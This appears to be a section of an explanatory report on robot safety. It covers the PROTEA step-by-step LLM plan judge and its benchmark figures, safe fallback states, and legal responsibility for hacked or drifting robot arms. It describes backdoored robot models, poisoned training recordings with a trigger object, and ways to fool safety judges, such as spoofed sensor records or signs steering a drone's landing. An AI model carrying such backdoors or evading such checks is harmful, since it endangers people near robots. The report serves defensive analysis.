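*PROTEA* first shortens the description of the room by removing objects unrelated to the plan. A language model, the judge, then checks the plan one action at a time. If it classifies an action as harmful, the robot stops. If it classifies the action as harmless, a second call to a language model updates the description, for instance to record that a glass now contains detergent, and the judge uses the new description to check the next action. This should help detect plans in which each step looks harmless on its own, such as pouring detergent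 into a glass and, several steps later, emptying the glass into a coffee maker.

The team tested it on household plans from a simulator called VirtualHome. They wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into 750 harmless plans. Fifty were direct, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on, and 41 had delayed consequences. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Six language models each acted as the judge. For comparison, each also judged the whole plan at once, with the full description of the room.

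The table gives results for the three models that were best at catching harmful plans in the simpler test. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful plans the judge caught, and the second is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Judge | Whole plan at once | *PROTEA*, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% / 90.2% | 92.4% / 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% / 96.3% | 85.6% / 75.4% |
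| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% / 92.9% | 94.6% / 68.9% |

With these judges, the more elaborate method caught about as many harmful plans but raised more false alarms. Between 19% and 31% of its alarms were false. Judging one step at a time seems to have made the models flag too much. They flagged the robot for approaching a bin, or for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but harmless.

*PROTEA* was more useful with the other three models. Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4 caught only 78.7%, 53.2% and 50.7% of harmful plans when they judged each plan as a whole. The step-by-step method raised these figures substantially. All six models are old by late-2026 standards, so a current model might do better with either method.

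Hardly any of a household's plans are malicious, so nearly all of *PROTEA*'s alarms in a home would probably be false, as with the *TMT* detector.

The design also depends on the judge being trustworthy and the description of the room being true. If the planner and the judge were built on the same language model, an attacker who poisoned that model might compromise both. Someone who fooled the camera could get bleach recorded as water, and the judge, reasoning correctly from that false record, would approve the plan. In a study described by The Robot Report, every language model tested approved at least one command that could have caused serious harm.

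*PROTEA* also checks the robot's plans but not its movements. If the plan is to put a mug in the dishwasher and a backdoor in the VLA makes the arm drop it, the judge won't detect the problem. *PROTEA* includes a demonstration in which a real robot carries out a harmful plan by throwing away a container of medicine, but it gives no detection rate for physical use.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, propose RoboGuard, another two-stage check on plans. They argue that traditional robot safety doesn't address the weaknesses of language models, and that the usual safeguards for language models don't account for physical danger. Both points favour using a plan checker together with a safety controller, which still limits the arm's speed and force if the checker fails.

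### Choosing a safe state

A safety controller needs a safe state to put the robot in. For the kitchen arm, this is usually a stop with the brakes on. But a stopped arm could still be pinning somebody against the counter, so a person needs a way to push it off. The arm also shouldn't drop what it is carrying. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has a "normal stop" that should not release the load unintentionally and is also meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop for everyday purposes.

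A drone that cuts its motors at 20 m hits the ground at about 70 km/h, so its fallback has to be a program that can fly. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies the Simplex design, in which a simple flight controller takes over from the complex one, to drones under attack. Other aircraft have the same problem. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground by performing a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

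A walking robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power to protect someone nearby could make the robot fall on them. Having it crouch or sit down first is safer, but that requires working balance software, which may itself be learned. A surgical robot may have an instrument inside a patient. Freezing the instrument is risky because the patient still breathes and moves, and withdrawing it automatically could tear tissue. The best choice is probably to hold the instrument with little force until the surgeon can remove it by hand.

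The more the safe state requires, the harder the simple controller is to verify, and the more of the robot must be out of the attacker's reach. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) says that building a provably safe fallback can be difficult, and proposes a version of Simplex that stays safe even if the fallback is faulty, provided the decision module is correct.

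An attacker can also target the safe state. The UC Santa Cruz team's tests of misleading text included drones making emergency landings. If a drone's fallback uses a vision-language model to choose where to land, an attacker could force an emergency and use a printed sign to influence where the drone comes down. A simpler fallback, such as descending slowly at a place the owner chose before take-off, would not depend on interpreting the scene.

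An attacker can sometimes disable a robot using only its stop command. For example, an intruder on the Vision 60's internal Wi-Fi network might strand the robot by sending an emergency stop. Requiring a cryptographic key for remote stops would prevent this, but not radio jamming. A jammer can stop a robot that is designed to halt when it loses contact with its operator, or keep the operator from stopping one that is designed to carry on. For a kitchen arm, stopping is clearly better, since the worst result is a delayed meal. A drone could return to its starting point or land, if it can do so without the radio.

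Frequent false stops may also lead people to loosen the limits. If an attacker made a factory robot stop twenty times a day, perhaps by moving something in front of its sensor, the staff might switch the sensor off. Recording the reason for each stop would help them find the cause before they resort to that.

Designers also have to decide when the complex controller may take over again. In the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently after a switch, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The version proposed in that paper returns control to the neural network when it is safe to do so, and retrains the network to behave better. This suits a network that has made an ordinary mistake, but a backdoored network could cause the same danger each time it regained control. After a serious stop, a person should therefore find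 out what happened before switching the network back on.

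## Who is responsible when a machine is hacked or drifts

A café buys one of the kitchen arms to make hot drinks and hand them to customers. The arm lets go of a mug of tea too early, and the tea scalds a customer's hand. The arm stays within its speed and force limits, so its safety controller does not stop it. Who could have prevented the burn depends on what made the gripper open.

### One accident with four causes

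Suppose an intruder got root access through a flaw that nobody had reported, and changed the program so that the gripper opens early. The intruder knew what the change would do and could have left the arm alone. The maker may not have known about this flaw, but it could have foreseen that somebody would look for one, and secure start-up would have kept the altered program from running after a restart. The café could have put the arm on a separate network. The company that supplied the maker's training recordings could not have prevented this, because the attack did not involve the recordings.

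Now suppose the arm's files are exactly the ones the maker released, but the maker trained the weights partly on a dataset it had bought. A contributor to that dataset had planted three recordings in which the gripper opens early when a blue sponge is in view, and the café has a blue sponge. This attacker chose the behaviour without knowing which café or customer it would affect. The dataset's supplier could have watched the recordings and noted who sent each one. The maker could have done the same before training, though its ordinary tests would probably have missed the backdoor. The café had no reason to suspect that a blue sponge would affect how the arm behaved.

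The accident could also happen without an attacker. Customers in a hurry tug at their mugs, and arms across the fleet record these handovers. Each retraining teaches the arms to let go at a slightly lighter tug, until a sleeve brushing the mug is enough. The customers are the data suppliers here, and most of them don't know they are training anything. The café's staff might notice more spills and report them. But only the maker can compare handovers across the whole fleet, and it could have caught the change with a fixed test of how hard a person has to pull.

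Finally, suppose an intruder rewrites the program through a flaw that a researcher had emailed the maker about six months earlier, and the maker never replied. The arm's files could be identical to those on an arm hacked through an unreported flaw, but here the maker knowingly left its customers exposed. If it had warned the café, the café could have unplugged the arm. The data supplier again had no part in it.

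The maker could have reduced the risk in every version, because it controls the design, updates, choice of training data and tests. But it isn't equally to blame in all of them, and a maker with good security and a careful release process might not be to blame at all for the unreported flaw.

### Whether learning leaves a responsibility gap

Blame is hardest to assign for the arm that drifted, because nobody wanted it to let go early. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some actions of learning machines, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. The argument has five premises:

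1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator, by describing what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for a machine that works as described, and the maker for one that doesn't.
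3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules while it works. Its maker can't predict what it will do in a particular situation, can't read what it has learned and can't rule out errors, because trial and error is how it learns.
4. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. Society won't give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

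A candle illustrates the second premise. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. For the third, Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. The maker didn't program the dog to gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy.

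The usual reply disputes the first premise, holding that people can be responsible for a failure if they controlled the decisions that led to it. The arm's maker chose to retrain the arm on customers' behaviour, decided what to test and sent out the new weights, even though it could not have predicted that this mug would fall on this morning. Similarly, people blame a driver who falls asleep and crashes for setting out tired, although the driver had no control over the car at the moment of the crash.

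Matthias comes close to conceding this in a footnote about a lift that learns from traffic in its building. He says the maker might be responsible for selling the lift if the manual didn't warn properly of the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. But it seems to be the main point in the scalded customer's case, because the decisions to sell and retrain the arm created the risk.

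In another footnote, Matthias argues that statistics don't help assign responsibility, because even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, a particular lift might not. But statistics do help in judging the maker's decision. A maker that knows its arms spill one drink in 10,000 can decide whether that rate is acceptable with boiling water, and other people can judge whether it decided well.

The third premise also fits the machines Matthias had in mind better than it fits most robots on sale now. He expected useful machines to keep learning while they operate, but commercial robots seem to get most of their new weights in separate releases, which their makers can test first. The continuously updated fleet in *Learning While Deploying* is much closer to Matthias's lift.

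Some of the gap remains, because it would be unfair to blame anyone if the maker ran a sensible handover test, followed up reports of spills and still missed the drift. But Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and the law can make somebody pay without blaming them. Matthias points out that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance. The gap therefore seems to be mainly about blame. It doesn't arise in the same way if somebody hacked the arm or planted the recordings, since that person chose to cause harm, although the police may never find them.

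### What makers have to build and record under EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. Makers must identify the software and data on which a machine's compliance depends, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Under these rules, the false setting in the ABB arm should have left a record. The machine's controls must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties".

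Under the Regulation, a machine that keeps learning has "self-evolving behaviour". It must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. The Regulation also prohibits hazardous changes to a machine's settings or rules, whether an operator makes them or the machine does while learning. The café arm's maker could comply by setting a minimum pull that the arm must detect before it releases a hot drink, and preventing retraining from changing that minimum.

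If a learned system performs a safety function, such as detecting people, an independent body has to assess it before sale. A VLA that only moves mugs probably doesn't need this assessment. The Regulation might not cover the same arm at all if a household buys it, because many household appliances are excluded and it isn't clear whether a robot arm is one.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals with drift and poisoning in separate paragraphs. The text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. If such a system keeps learning after sale, its developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later input. This duty fits the delivery robot that learned from its own passes better than the café arm, which learned from impatient customers. Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout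 a system's life, which would cover both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of a shift in data, alongside ordinary changes such as a hospital's new X-ray machine.

Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison training data or pre-trained components. That would cover both the planted recordings and a backdoored base model.

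In July 2026, however, the European Union amended the AI Act so that Article 15 will not apply directly to AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks, explains that the change is meant to reorganise makers' duties rather than remove them, but that its effect will depend on the Commission's wording. Robot makers therefore can't yet know exactly what they will have to do about poisoning.

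The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software and a data connection, so it should apply to the arm in a café or a home. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers to fix security flaws with free updates, normally for at least five years. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw must also send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. The maker that ignored the researcher's email would breach the duty to fix the flaw, once that duty applies, but the 24-hour duty would begin only when it learned of the attack. Accidental drift triggers neither duty unless it creates a weakness an attacker could exploit.

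The national response team that receives a report normally passes it on to teams in other countries. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when the team may delay this, for example if an attacker has compromised the reporting platform.

These laws take effect at different times, as does the Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation.

| Rule | Date it applies from |
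|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting exploited flaws | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15: high-risk uses that the Act lists itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: main duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15: AI in other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
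| Matching AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

As of 5 December 2026, the European Union was applying only the reporting duty. The July amendment had postponed Article 15 because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Industry groups wanted a similar delay for the Machinery Regulation's main cybersecurity requirements, to match the date in the Cyber Resilience Act. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that the requirements were unclear and that the relevant standards would arrive too late for makers to use. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed this delay and a second request to postpone independent assessment of learned safety functions until at least two years after the Commission had finished its guidance on them. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*,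 a list updated in late July 2026, includes neither delay. Neither appears to have been adopted since, so makers should plan for 20 January 2027.

### Who compensates the injured customer

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets injured people claim compensation from a maker without proving carelessness. They must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale.

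This avoids most of Matthias's problem, because a court can order the maker of the drifted arm to pay without deciding that anyone could have predicted the spill.

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. This defence would suit makers of learning robots, which can drift after sale. But the Directive removes it if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the cause is within the maker's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. The defence would therefore fail if the maker's retraining caused the weights to drift, if an update contained poisoned weights, or if the maker never fixed the flaw.

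If a defect in the arm contributed to the harm, a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the maker owes the customer. But a successful attack doesn't by itself show that the arm was defective. An arm with very good security might offer all the safety that people are entitled to expect and still be hacked by an exceptionally skilled intruder, and its maker would then have a reasonable case for paying nothing. The maker of the drifted arm could hardly use this argument, because its own retraining produced the behaviour.

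The maker could also argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof that some backdoors are undetectable seems to give this defence little support here. Their constructions assume that the attacker controls the training, and somebody could have discovered the three planted recordings by watching them. The defence looks stronger for a hidden trait that arrived in normal-looking data, as in subliminal learning.

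It is less clear whether the dataset's supplier is liable. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the product, and a component can be intangible. But the recordings may not count as a component, because the arm contains only the weights calculated from them during training. The customer can avoid this question by claiming from the arm's maker. The maker may have to settle it to recover money from the supplier, unless their contract already does.

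The café is not normally liable under the Directive, because it neither made nor sold the arm. It may still be liable for carelessness under national law, for instance if staff kept using an arm that had been spilling drinks all week. A failure by the café to install a security update wouldn't reduce the maker's liability to the customer. A home owner who ignored the same update and was then burned might receive less compensation, because a court can take an injured person's own fault into account.

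The Directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for work, so a factory with ruined workpieces, as in the ABB study, would need another legal basis for its claim. It also excludes products placed on the market before it applies. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the new rules into national law. An arm that the café bought in November 2026 stays under the older rules, even if it drifts in 2029.

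### Rules in the United States and China

As of 2025, the United States had no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act. A 2020 federal law sets security conditions for the connected devices that government agencies buy. California has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features since 2020. For devices that people can log in to from outside the local network, a unique password on each unit is one way to comply. Only public officials can enforce the California law, so an injured customer would rely mainly on state product liability and negligence law. Some robots face stricter rules. Since 2023, for example, makers of connected medical devices have had to give the US Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling security flaws.

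China has a broader duty to report flaws. Under rules in force since September 2021, a maker that learns of a security flaw in its networked product must report it to the industry ministry within two days, even if nobody has exploited it. A maker in China that ignored the researcher's email would have broken this rule after two days. The same rules restrict what researchers may publish before a fix is available.

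Chinese law on compensation may be more favorable to the maker of a robot that has drifted. The Product Quality Law exempts makers from liability if the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation. However, the Civil Code requires makers to act on defects they discover later, for example by warning customers or recalling the product.

Neither country's legislators wrote these rules specifically for robots that keep learning. The rules cover an intruder who exploits a flaw much more clearly than a robot whose behaviour changes through retraining.

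### Telling a hacked machine from a drifted one in court

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the scalded customer may not need to find out what went wrong inside the arm. A court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, and dropping hot tea probably qualifies. It also presumes one if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the case is too technically difficult for the customer to prove, showing that a defect is likely can be enough. The maker may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

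The customer, then, has much the same claim whether the arm was hacked or drifted. The difference still matters to everyone else, because an attack may trigger the 24-hour report and a criminal investigation, while innocent drift triggers neither. Criminal law may also be easier to apply to an intruder than to a contributor who planted recordings, because the contributor had permission to send data.

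If the arm kept a trustworthy record of the software it loaded, an expert could begin by comparing that record with the maker's release to see whether somebody had altered the stored copy. If the two match, the cause may lie in the training or in something the arm saw or heard.

The expert could tell a backdoor from drift by testing successive versions of the weights with and without the blue sponge in view, but only if they think to try the sponge. A backdoor should make the arm let go early only when the sponge is in view, and probably only from one version onwards. Drift should appear as a gradual fall in the pull needed to make the arm let go, with or without the sponge.

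An attacker who steered the drift could produce the same gradual fall as impatient customers, so the court would need records of who supplied the recordings and evidence of what they intended, such as messages between them. Evidence that the maker ignored a known flaw would also come from outside the arm, from the researcher's email and the maker's internal discussions.

The records that the Machinery Regulation requires would help only partly. A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover the five years after each upload. For machines that keep learning, the maker must retain data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so the decision data could be gone before the case begins. Under the Regulation, both kinds of record also serve "exclusively"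 to demonstrate compliance to the authorities. The Product Liability Directive lets a court order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, but it isn't clear whether that power covers these records.

Neither of these record-keeping rules mentions training recordings or old weights, which an expert would need to tell a poisoned arm from a drifted one. A court can order the maker to disclose only evidence the maker still has, so a maker that deletes its old versions after each release may leave the expert nothing to compare.
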